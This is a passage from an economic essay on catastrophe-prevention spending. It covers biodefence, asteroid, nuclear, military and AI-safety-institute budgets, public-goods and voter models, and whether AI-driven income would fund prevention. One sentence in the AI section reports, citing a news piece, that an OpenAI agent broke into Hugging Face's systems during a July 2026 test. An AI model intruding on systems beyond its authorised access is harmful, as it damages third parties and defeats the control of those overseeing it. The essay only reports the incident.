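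A wider definition gives a much larger total. Leader's Edge (2025), a trade magazine, puts the combined funding of federal biodefence organisations at over $20 billion in 2024, or about $700 per $1 million of GDP. That total includes basic research that also serves other purposes. The magazine reports that the Trump administration began cutting many of these programmes in early 2025, when the United States was richer than ever.

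The European Union also responded to Covid-19 by creating a health emergency authority in 2021, with a planned budget of €6 billion over six years, or roughly €60 a year per €1 million of GDP. That is close to the American figure for BARDA and BioShield, although Europeans have lower incomes. In 2024, European governments cut €1 billion from the wider health programme that funds part of this work, to fund other priorities.

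International bodies have had similar trouble keeping donors' attention. In 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to fund vaccines for epidemic diseases. In March 2022, while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, CEPI sought $3.5 billion and donors pledged about $1.5 billion. The same year, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, set up by governments to help fill this gap, started with about $2 billion in total. In 2025, after the United States had decided to leave WHO, the organization's members approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, a fifth less than WHO had first proposed.

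### Asteroids

American spending on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them (planetary defence) has grown much faster than income. The figures up to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), and the later ones from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget | Per $1 million of GDP |
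|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million | $0.20 |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $1.30 |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $2.30 |
| 2019 | $157 million | $7.30 |
| 2024 | $297 million | $10 |
| 2026 (requested) | $304 million | $9.50 |
| 2028 (planned) | $81 million | $2.30 |

Income per person rose by about a quarter between 2008 and 2024, after inflation. If this rise had caused the whole increase in spending, the income elasticity would be above 15, which is far too high to be plausible.

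Dreier, who works on space policy at the Planetary Society, attributes the growth mostly to politics. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money to do it. By 2019 NASA had found about 40% of them. The budget first jumped when the Obama administration planned to send astronauts to an asteroid. It jumped again when NASA proposed to move one into orbit around the Moon. Both plans required a better list of asteroids. The next big rise paid for DART, a spacecraft that later hit an asteroid to change its path. Dreier suspects that Congress took an interest partly because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary mission planned.

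These increases were not a response to a disaster either. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, but the White House had already decided on the 2014 increase.

The budget is due to fall in 2028 because most of it now pays for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids, and running the telescope will cost far less than building and launching it. The fall does not mean that the United States will care less about asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, and a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for 2027, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. People will be safer with the telescope in orbit, even though the budget will take a smaller share of GDP.

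Europe's main contribution is Hera, a €363 million mission to study the asteroid that DART hit. Its cost averages about €4 a year per €1 million of the participating countries' GDP over the five years from its approval to its launch in 2024.

### Nuclear weapons and armies

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Congress started a programme to help the successor states secure and dismantle their weapons. Congress made $400 million available for the first year, or about $60 per $1 million of GDP. By 2025 the programme's funding had fallen to about $350 million, or $11 per $1 million of GDP, partly because it had finished much of its original work. American incomes had grown by more than half over the same period. The US Department of Energy now spends more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, about $2.4 billion in 2025, or $80 per $1 million of GDP. The same department spent about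 $19 billion that year on maintaining and modernising America's own warheads.

Governments also regard armies as protection against catastrophe, and they spend far more on them than on anything else in this section. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that world military spending reached $2.7 trillion in 2024, or 2.5% of global GDP. The United States spent 3.4% of its GDP.

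Military spending has the longest record available, and it does not look like spending on a luxury good. American military spending fell from about 14% of GDP in 1953, during the Korean War, to about 9% in 1968, during the Vietnam War, and about 3% in 2000. The share rose again after the attacks of September 2001. Income per person nearly quadrupled between 1953 and 2024. In Europe, military budgets grew quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although incomes had hardly changed. The level of threat explains these changes much better than income does.

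More military spending can also increase the danger. If one country builds missiles to deter an attack, its rival may fear a first strike and build more of its own. Each government may believe it is buying safety, but a war between them would now kill more people. Both might also keep their missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. The luxury argument depends on the assumption that societies use their money to lower the hazard rate, but the rate may rise if a richer world spends its extra safety budget on weapons.

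Some of the most useful measures against nuclear war would cost very little. Shulman and Thornley list taking American missiles off high alert, keeping AI systems out of the command of nuclear weapons, and agreeing not to launch cyberattacks on other countries' nuclear command systems. The obstacles lie mostly in military strategy and diplomacy, so a tenfold rise in income would not make these steps much easier.

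### Public AI safety bodies

Britain created the first government institute for testing advanced AI in 2023, and the United States and Canada followed. The institutes' budgets do not rise with income per person.

| Country | Approximate yearly budget | Per million of GDP, in the same currency |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million | £22 |
| Canada | C$10 million | C$3 |
| United States | $10 million | $0.30 |

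These figures date from 2024 and 2025. The United States is much richer per person than Britain, but the share of GDP it gave its institute was about a seventieth of Britain's. The American figure leaves out other public money for AI safety, such as $20 million in National Science Foundation research grants, but adding those grants would hardly change the comparison. Britain's government had made AI safety a priority and held the first international summit on it.

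A larger American budget would not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, an extra $100 million is justified if it saves ten American lives on average. For a risk that could kill everyone, that requires lowering the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 34 million. But the money might have no effect at all, for instance if the institute had no access to the most dangerous systems.

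### Richer and poorer countries

Poor countries face a harder choice. In 2017 a World Bank working group estimated that basic preparedness for epidemics would cost most countries around a dollar per person per year. Governments of low-income countries spend only about $10 per person on health, so preparedness would take about a tenth of their health budgets. In the United States, it would take a tiny fraction of a percent. This helps explain why poor countries are less prepared and depend heavily on foreign money.

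This supports the claim that growth makes prevention affordable, but it does not show that prevention is a luxury good. If a basic system costs about a dollar per person, a country that gets ten times richer can pay for it with a much smaller share of its income. The share keeps rising only if the country also buys better protection, such as vaccines for diseases that don't exist yet. Among rich countries and regions, the richest show little sign of doing this more than the others. The European Union spends about the same share of its income on emergency vaccines and drugs as the United States, and Britain spends a far larger share than the United States on testing AI.

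More preparation does not always mean fewer deaths. The Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' ability to deal with epidemics, ranked the United States first in 2019. Covid-19 then killed a larger share of the population there than in most other rich countries.

We can't estimate an income elasticity by comparing these budgets across years. Most of the series cover less than 20 years, during which American incomes rose by a quarter or less, and building one telescope or responding to one anthrax attack can change spending more than such a small rise in income might. The danger also changed. Spending on AI safety was close to zero in 2010 because few people thought AI was dangerous, not because incomes were too low. Comparing areas within one country, as the oil-price study of health spending did, would reveal little because national governments pay for most catastrophe prevention.

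The records show that income has not been the main cause of large changes in these budgets. They also show that the United States, despite its present wealth, spends less than the value its own government places on a life would justify. The next section examines why. Income could still have a slow effect that these large changes hide, and it might become visible over a century or after a tenfold rise in wealth.

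### What budgets leave out

Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or a little over $1 per $1 million of world GDP. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate of what societies sacrifice to reduce this risk, because it leaves out the consumption people lose when regulations restrict dangerous activities. It also leaves out work done mainly to prevent smaller disasters but that lowers the risk of extinction too. A disease-monitoring network, for example, looks for ordinary outbreaks as well as civilisation-ending ones.

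Both points are reasonable, and the second helps explain why the budgets above are so much larger than Ord's total. Nobody has measured how much consumption people lose because of safety rules. But even if all these efforts really cost 100 times Ord's figure, that would be about $120 per $1 million of GDP, less than a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley recommend for the United States.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the share of resources spent on existential safety has only risen as technology has advanced. Three centuries ago, people had almost no concept of humanity destroying itself, so they spent nothing on preventing it. This fits their model, but new dangers could also explain the rise, since even a very rich society in 1726 would have had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses to guard against.

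## What greater wealth changes when preferences stay the same

The United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes, judging by the value its own government places on a life. Whether a tenfold rise in income would correct this depends on why the government spends so little. Higher income makes people willing to pay more for things they already care about, but it does not by itself make a government notice a danger or care about people it has been ignoring.

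### Three meanings of "unchanged preferences"

To an economist, a person's preferences stay the same if their utility function does, even though their choices may change a great deal. In the earlier example with a γ of 2, someone who consumes ten times as much but has the same utility function values a year of life at 118 times as many dollars.

In ordinary speech, keeping the same priorities can mean dividing the budget in the same way. A government that spent 0.1% of national income on prevention when the country was poor would still spend 0.1% when the country was rich, so its spending would grow only as fast as income. NATO members follow a rule of this kind when they promise to spend a fixed share of GDP on defence.

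A third possibility is that the government gives an outcome no weight at all. If it does not care about deaths abroad, it will spend nothing to prevent them at any level of income. If it gives them even a very small weight, greater wealth can lead it to spend. Suppose a government values a foreign life at 1% of a domestic one, or $100,000 when the value of a statistical life (VSL) at home is $10 million. It rejects a vaccine programme that would save foreign lives for $500,000 each. If its VSL rises tenfold and the programme's cost stays the same, it values a foreign life at $1 million and pays for the programme.

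Decision-makers who neglect the benefits of prevention usually still count some of them. The counted share, k, is the fraction of the true benefit that a decision-maker takes into account. The next table shows the most a government would pay to prevent one expected death, starting from a VSL of $10 million.

| Counted share | Today | Ten times richer, VSL elasticity 0.55 | Ten times richer, elasticity 1 | Ten times richer, elasticity 1.5 |
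|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | $10 million | $35 million | $100 million | $316 million |
| k = 0.2 | $2 million | $7 million | $20 million | $63 million |
| k = 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With an elasticity of 1, a government that counts a fifth of the benefit will end up paying up to $20 million per death prevented, twice what would be justified today. If costs have not risen, it will fund every programme that it wrongly rejects today. But because its people will be richer, programmes that cost as much as $100 million per death prevented will be worth funding, and it will reject those that cost more than $20 million. If the danger has not changed, funding the programmes it rejects today will make people much safer, but the programmes it still rejects will matter more if technology has made the world more dangerous. With an elasticity of 0.55, which fits many estimates for rich countries,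 the government will still reject some programmes that are justified today.

### Catastrophes that take money instead of lives

The wealth effect disappears if a catastrophe only cuts everyone's consumption by a fixed percentage. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study catastrophes of this kind.

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability p and would destroy a share φ of consumption. The largest share s that people would give up to avoid it satisfies:

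(1 − s)^(1−γ) = (1 − p) + p · (1 − φ)^(1−γ)

Consumption cancels out of this formula. So does the constant ū, since people are alive whether or not the catastrophe happens. With a γ of 2, people would give up 2.4% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of losing 20% of it. Someone who consumes $50,000 a year would pay about $1,200, and someone who consumes $500,000 would pay about $12,000. The richer person stands to lose ten times as many dollars, but 2.4% of their consumption is also ten times as many dollars.

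The result is very different when people might die. In the earlier example, which had the same γ and a small risk of losing a year of life, the share of consumption a person would give up rose more than tenfold when consumption rose tenfold.

Martin and Pindyck mainly asked which catastrophes a society should prevent when it faces several. They found in 2015 that preventing all of them may be wrong, even if preventing each one would be worthwhile on its own. Nine programmes that each cost 10% of consumption would together leave people with only 39% of it, and each further cut hurts more than the last. In 2021 they added lost lives, which greatly increased the harm from disasters. But they treated these losses, too, as equivalent to a proportional cut in consumption, so there is still no wealth effect, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out.

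Real disasters usually destroy both lives and income. If the luxury argument is right about lives, a much richer society would spend a growing share of its income on protection from pandemics and nuclear war, but it would have no such reason to do so for financial crashes or power cuts.

### Benefits that fall on other countries

Preventing a pandemic benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model of this problem. Each contributor divides their income between their own consumption and the public good, taking what everyone else gives as fixed. Under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one set of contributions in which nobody wants to change their own.

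The table compares two kinds of preferences in a world of ten identical countries, each of which gets a tenth of the total benefit from prevention. In the first, the ten countries together would do best to spend 1% of their income on prevention at every level of wealth. In the second, consumption has a γ of 2, so prevention is a luxury.

| Preferences | Income of each country | Share each country chooses to give | Share that would be best for all ten |
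|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Constant share | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Luxury | $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Luxury | $10 trillion | 1% | 8.4% |

Richer countries give more in both cases. If prevention is a luxury, their total spending rises almost a hundredfold, from $10 billion to about $980 billion. But each country still compares the full cost of a contribution with its own share of the benefit, so together they spend only about an eighth of what would be best for them all. That is only slightly above the earlier share, when they spent a tenth of what was best at the time.

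Bergstrom and colleagues showed that a small redistribution of income among contributors to a public good does not change the total they give. If $1 billion moves from one country to another, the recipient gives $1 billion more and the other gives $1 billion less, so both consume as much as before.

A large change in one country's income can narrow the gap between actual spending and the level that would be best for everyone. Suppose only one of the ten countries becomes ten times richer, and all have the constant-share preferences. It then gives $100 billion, and the other nine give nothing because they already get more protection than they would have bought. That $100 billion is more than half of the $190 billion that would be best for everyone, because the rich country now has over half of the world's income and so over half of the world's total willingness to pay for prevention. Real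 governments seldom stop giving, partly because their contributions also buy jobs and influence.

*Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) showed that when there are several public goods, contributors usually provide too little in total and choose the wrong mix. A richer world might therefore still lack protection that no country wants enough to buy alone, even if it has plenty of the protection that some country wants for itself.

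Foreign aid provides some evidence that wealth does not by itself increase the weight that governments give to foreigners. Rich countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in aid in the early 1960s and about 0.3% in 2024, although their people had become roughly three times richer. This evidence is limited because aid serves many purposes besides preventing catastrophes.

However, ignoring other countries explains only part of the neglect. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what the United States should spend counted only benefits to Americans and was still far above actual spending.

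### Asteroids and careless laboratories

In the examples so far, contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods work differently. He imagined an island where each landowner builds the part of the sea wall that crosses their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so everyone's protection depends on that "weakest link." Other goods depend on the most effective contribution, or "best shot." If several batteries fire at an incoming missile, one hit protects everyone.

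Deflecting an asteroid is close to a best-shot good. Suppose a deflection system costs $20 billion and is worth $4 billion to the richest country, so nobody builds it. If that country becomes ten times richer and values protection in proportion, the system is worth $40 billion to it, so it builds the system alone and protects the whole world. The country still ignores everyone else's benefit, but this no longer matters because the world does not need a second system. Wealth can therefore eliminate this kind of neglect, unless the cost rises as fast as incomes.

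Laboratory safety is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a 0.01% yearly chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, and one careless laboratory has a 5% chance.

| | Yearly chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| At the start | 5.9% |
| The 99 careful laboratories become ten times safer | 5.1% |
| The careless laboratory becomes as safe as the others were at the start | 1.0% |

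The 99 careful laboratories could spend enormous sums and barely change the danger, so whether wealth helps depends on the careless one. If it is careless because it cannot afford proper equipment, and its country shares in the growth, it will probably improve. Hirshleifer found that similar people neglect a weakest-link good much less than an ordinary public good, since each knows that their lapse would undo everyone else's work. But growth may bypass that country, or the laboratory's director may think the precautions are unnecessary.

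Richer countries could pay to make the careless laboratory safe, as the United States paid to secure Soviet weapons in the 1990s, but they would need the owner's consent. A secret weapons programme is harder still to deal with. Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites research by Jaime Yassif and colleagues on the difference between terrorists and states. Terrorists mostly lack the ability to make biological weapons, so restricting access to materials and knowledge can stop them. Governments can often evade such controls because they have money and trained staff. Stopping governments depends on changing their intentions, and greater wealth would make the weapons easier to afford.

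### Benefits to future people

People who have not been born cannot vote, sue or pay anyone to protect them, which is why Leigh calls human extinction the ultimate market failure. Governments consider future people's interests only as far as people alive today care about them, and ordinary economic methods may give those interests almost no weight. Economists often discount future income by 3% to 5% a year. Leigh points out that discounting lives at 5% would make Christopher Columbus's life count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

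Growth can make people more willing to pay for a concern they already have, though it does not change the discount rate a government applies to future lives. Shulman and Thornley discuss "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but could improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. If Americans would each pay $1 a year for them, the government could justify spending about $340 million a year. If Americans were ten times richer and would each pay $10, it could justify $3.4 billion. Shulman and Thornley hope to increase this willingness mainly by persuading people to care more about the future, which would be a change in preferences rather than a wealth effect.

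They also argue that governments could achieve almost as much by applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis as by giving future people overwhelming importance. Many measures that protect people alive today also protect their descendants. If they are right, lack of concern for future people is not the main reason governments spend too little now.

### Voters who reward relief

Elected governments may neglect prevention because it does not win votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea in an influential paper, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each of about 3,100 counties, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election, separating disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then compared changes in spending with changes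 in the vote for the president's party, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide swings.

A county that received $10 per person in relief instead of $1 gave the president's party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in total. The four-year estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. These figures are also averages over past projects, and the next project would probably achieve less.

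Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to relief for purposes such as clearing debris. Simple short-sightedness does not explain the results well, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects, even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term.

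Spending moved in the direction these incentives suggest. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on preparedness. The preparedness figure rises to $3.55 if it includes a new programme of grants for firefighters, most of which were related to terrorism. Americans had become about a third richer in the meantime, so relief grew much faster than income, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell.

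Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Republicans and people who distrusted the government also favoured prevention. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did.

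Voters also tend to approve prevention when they can vote on it directly. Gilens and colleagues found 11 proposals for disaster preparedness that American state legislatures had put to voters in general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislatures' proposals on all subjects. The sample is small, and politicians may have scheduled these votes for times when people were worried about disasters. California voters, for example, approved $4.1 billion for flood protection the year after Hurricane Katrina.

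Both studies can be right. Survey respondents knew what each governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a strengthened levee. Voters may want prevention but fail to reward it because they don't know who provided it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their voters care more about relief than prevention. If voters' lack of information explains the difference between the studies, greater wealth would make them want more prevention, but they still wouldn't know which politicians had provided it.

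Wealth might still weaken the bias slightly. A relief cheque matters less to someone with ten times the income, so politicians would have to send larger cheques to win the same gratitude. But richer people also own more expensive houses and would expect more compensation after a flood.

### Dangers that people misjudge

A government that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe also underestimates the benefit of preventing it. If the yearly chance is 0.1% and officials believe it is 0.01%, they count only a tenth of the benefit. If they believe the catastrophe is impossible, they count no benefit and won't spend money to prevent it, however wealthy the country becomes.

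Underestimates of a danger are hard to correct when there is no record of past cases. Leigh contrasts rare catastrophes with house fires, which affect about 1 in 300 homes a year in the figure he uses. Insurers and fire services can plan for a danger that common. For extinction, people must rely on models and expert judgement, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. A government could also overestimate a danger and spend too much on it, and growth would then increase the waste.

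Fear of a disaster also fades with time. At the end of 2006, a little over a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the two top priorities for rebuilding, Healy and Malhotra report. By the middle of 2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as the top concern. The difference in the questions' wording can hardly explain so large a drop, and neither can income, since residents' wealth changed little in those 18 months.

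People also respond too weakly to the size of a risk. In the surveys described earlier, people would pay only about 50% more for twice as much protection. If that pattern held over a much wider range, they would pay about 60 times as much for 1,000 times as much protection. A tenfold rise in income might multiply what they would pay for either level of protection by ten, but the larger benefit would be just as undervalued relative to the smaller one. A rich society that followed these answers could spend heavily on minor hazards and still neglect the worst ones.

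Money can sometimes buy better knowledge of dangers. Leigh notes that astronomers and seismologists have become much better at detecting threats from asteroids and supervolcanoes. A richer society could fund more research of this kind, but officials will only pay to measure a danger they already take seriously. Researchers also have no instrument that can show how likely a government is to start a nuclear war.

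### Industries that gain from weak rules

A company may know exactly how dangerous its product is and sell it anyway, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a product has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, however many people die. Its own expected loss is therefore at most $2 million a year, or 0.2% of the expected harm.

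Suppose everyone becomes ten times richer and the company becomes worth ten times as much. If the VSL rises tenfold, the company still counts 0.2% of the harm. If the VSL has an income elasticity of 1.5, the dollar value of the harm grows about 32-fold while the most the company can lose grows only tenfold, so the company counts about 0.06%. In this case, safety being a luxury good makes the company ignore a larger share of the harm. A company with larger profits can also spend more on lobbying against rules that would threaten those profits.

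Richer voters might demand stricter rules, and a richer government could hire better inspectors. But each of the many people who would benefit from a rule gains only a little, while the company's owners may lose a great deal. Requiring companies to insure against the full harm they could cause would directly raise the share of that harm they take into account, at any level of income.

The Australian Treasury lecture extends this argument to growth as a whole. In Leigh's framework, the chance of extinction rises with a society's dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design pathogens, and falls with its capacity for defence, such as disease surveillance. Companies and states can capture most of the gains from new capabilities, but much of the benefit from defence goes to rivals, other countries and future generations. Left alone, an economy therefore invests too much in dangerous capabilities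 and too little in defence.

Leigh thinks growth can make people safer. Early cities and factories raised death rates, but development later paid for sanitation, hospitals and safer workplaces. He thinks technologies such as nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI are different because they make irreversible harm possible. If a country doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction, its GDP figures greatly overstate how much better off it is. He would let growth continue but change the mix of innovation, with more investment in safeguards and closer scrutiny of dangerous technologies. The lecture does not estimate how skewed investment currently is towards dangerous capabilities, so it identifies a plausible cause of neglect but not the size of its effect.

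Competition between countries can produce the same bias without any lobbying. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes a comment by Shulman, who argued that countries could have both high consumption and very low risk if they could solve the problems of rivalry and of harm to others. Otherwise, "the level of consumption is not key", since even a very rich country may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest.

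### A government that counts a fifth of the benefit

All these causes lower the counted share. The following illustration uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of existential risk, described earlier, to show how much difference that makes as a society grows richer. It uses their simulation values (α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5), but they do not make this calculation. It holds the value of the future fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

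In the model, a government starts to give up consumption for safety when the benefit it counts equals the cost. If it counts only a share k of the benefit, it waits until technology is more advanced by a factor of:

(1/k)^(1/(α + γ − 1))

If k is 0.2, this is 5^(1/1.5), or 2.9. At 2% growth, technology takes 54 years to advance that far. Once the government has started to act, the hazard it tolerates at each level of technology is higher by a factor of:

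(1/k)^(β/(β + γ − 1))

This is 5^0.8, or about 3.6. The table follows both governments from the moment when the one that counts everything starts to act.

| Technology | Years at 2% growth | Consumption given up, k = 1 | Consumption given up, k = 0.2 | Hazard, k = 1 | Hazard, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 54 | 47% | 0% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 115 | 75% | 52% | 0.63 | 2.3 |
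| 100 | 230 | 94% | 88% | 0.40 | 1.4 |

The negligent government eventually spends almost as large a share of its potential consumption on safety as the other government does. But it leaves its people with 12% of potential consumption, compared with 6% under the other government, and in this model that difference makes the hazard 3.6 times as high. Someone who looked only at its budget might therefore wrongly conclude that wealth had ended the neglect.

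The delay and the higher hazard both lower humanity's chance of survival. If the yearly hazard is 0.18% when the first government starts to act, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from then on is about 64% under that government and 23% under the negligent one.

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the online discussion of the first draft, Trammell suggested that researchers compare the value of faster growth with that of better international coordination. This example allows one such comparison, because coordination would make governments count benefits to each other. Technology only has to triple before the negligent government acts as cautiously as the other one did at the start. Matching the other government's hazard takes much more growth, because the hazard falls so slowly as wealth grows. To reduce the hazard as much as counting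 the full benefit would reduce it immediately, technology would have to advance another 625-fold, which takes 322 years at 2% growth or 64 at 10%. With a γ of 2, a 25-fold advance would be enough, which takes 161 years at 2% growth or 32 at 10%.

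## Whether income from AI would reach prevention, and in time

Even the negligent government eventually acted as the economy grew, because incomes rose along with technology and the government could tax all of that income. Neither condition is certain with AI. Its dangers could arrive before much of the income does, and the income could go to people whom no government manages to tax. AI also changes the cost of safety, which would matter even in a country that got no richer.

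### How much richer AI has made people so far

By late 2026, AI had probably raised American incomes by 1% or less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate how the economy would have fared without the data-centre boom. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. But they imported most of the equipment, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Share prices also rose, which led people to spend more and brought the total to about 0.6%. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that imports reduce AI investment's contribution to American growth.

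These gains come from extra demand, which cannot make a country ten times richer. That would take much higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. But productivity grew by only 0.07% on a measure that counts machinery as well as labour and adjusts for how intensively companies use both.

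A gain this small can't have had much effect on the demand for safety. If incomes are 0.6% higher and the VSL has an income elasticity of 1.5, people will pay about 0.9% more for the same protection. An increase of that size would add about $17 million to the $1.9 billion American budget for emergency vaccines and drugs. In October 2026 Britain put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Worry about what AI can do explains such a decision far better than wealth from AI does.

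Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. Furman is more optimistic and expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The table treats productivity growth as income growth. Growiec and Prettner associate its two fastest rates with AI taking over the major decisions.

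| Yearly growth | Income after ten years (today = 1) | Years until income is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.2 | 154 |
| 2.5% | 1.3 | 92 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 23 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 12 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 |

If Furman is right, a tenfold rise is most of a century away, and AI could be dangerous sooner. An OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Anyone with access to a new model can misuse it on the day it comes out, but companies need years to learn how to profit from it. Furman told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI well. He said most had not adopted it on a large scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it.

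### Who would get the income

Suppose a country has 100 people with equal incomes, and its average income rises tenfold. The gain might be shared equally, or one person might get all of it and end up with 901 times their original income. The table shows how much the country's total willingness to pay for safety would grow in each case.

| Income elasticity of the VSL | Everyone ten times richer | One person gets the whole gain |
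|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 271-fold |

If safety is a luxury good, total demand for it is highest when wealth is concentrated. But more than 99% of that demand then comes from one person, so prevention depends on what that person decides to fund.

The other 99 people may still get more protection if they can tax the rich one. Under a tax proportional to income, each of them used to pay 1% of the cost of any public programme and now pays 0.1%, so they will vote for programmes up to ten times as expensive even though they value safety no more than before. If the rich person avoids the tax, the others will support no more prevention than they did when the country was poor.

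So far the gains from AI have gone largely to shareholders. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of all shares.

Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and are taxed at 30%, while profits and other capital income are taxed at 15%. The government collects 24% of national income. AI then multiplies national income tenfold, and wages fall to 10% of it. If tax rates stay the same, revenue rises about sevenfold. If companies move enough of their profits abroad to cut the tax on capital income to 5%, revenue only triples. If capital income escapes tax completely, revenue rises by only a quarter.

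Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, conclude that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour. They would treat AI services that people buy for themselves differently from AI that companies use in production. A tax on a personal AI assistant works much like a sales tax, but a tax on the computers that design a factory's products makes production more expensive and can slow the growth that later revenue depends on. A flat tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, would apply to both uses.

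Consumption taxes may eventually raise too little money. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* describes a second stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, leaving people's consumption too small a share of the economy to tax for enough revenue. The economists compare taxing these systems to harvesting wood. Wood cut this year cannot keep growing, so the best rate of cutting, like the best tax rate, depends on how much people care about the future. A patient society would tax the systems lightly at first, which would leave less money for prevention in the early years, when it might be needed most.

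Tax systems have adapted to large economic changes before, but slowly. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares possible tax changes in response to AI with the introduction of modern income taxes in the early twentieth century and the spread of value-added taxes in its second half, and notes that such reforms sometimes came late.

### Countries that struck oil

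A government that gets its money from oil does not need its people's taxes, so it has less reason to give them what they want. Equatorial Guinea, for example, found large offshore oil fields in the 1990s and soon had one of the highest average incomes in Africa. Human Rights Watch reported that the government devoted only 2% to 3% of its budget to health and education in 2008 and 2011, and the country's childhood vaccination rates were among the lowest in the world.

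Such money can fail to benefit the public in democracies too. The economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian municipalities that receive royalties from oil fields off their coasts. These municipalities offer a fairly clean test of the money's effect, since the location of the oil is a matter of luck and the rigs employ few local people. The municipalities with oil reported spending much more on public services, but their residents' living conditions improved little, if at all.

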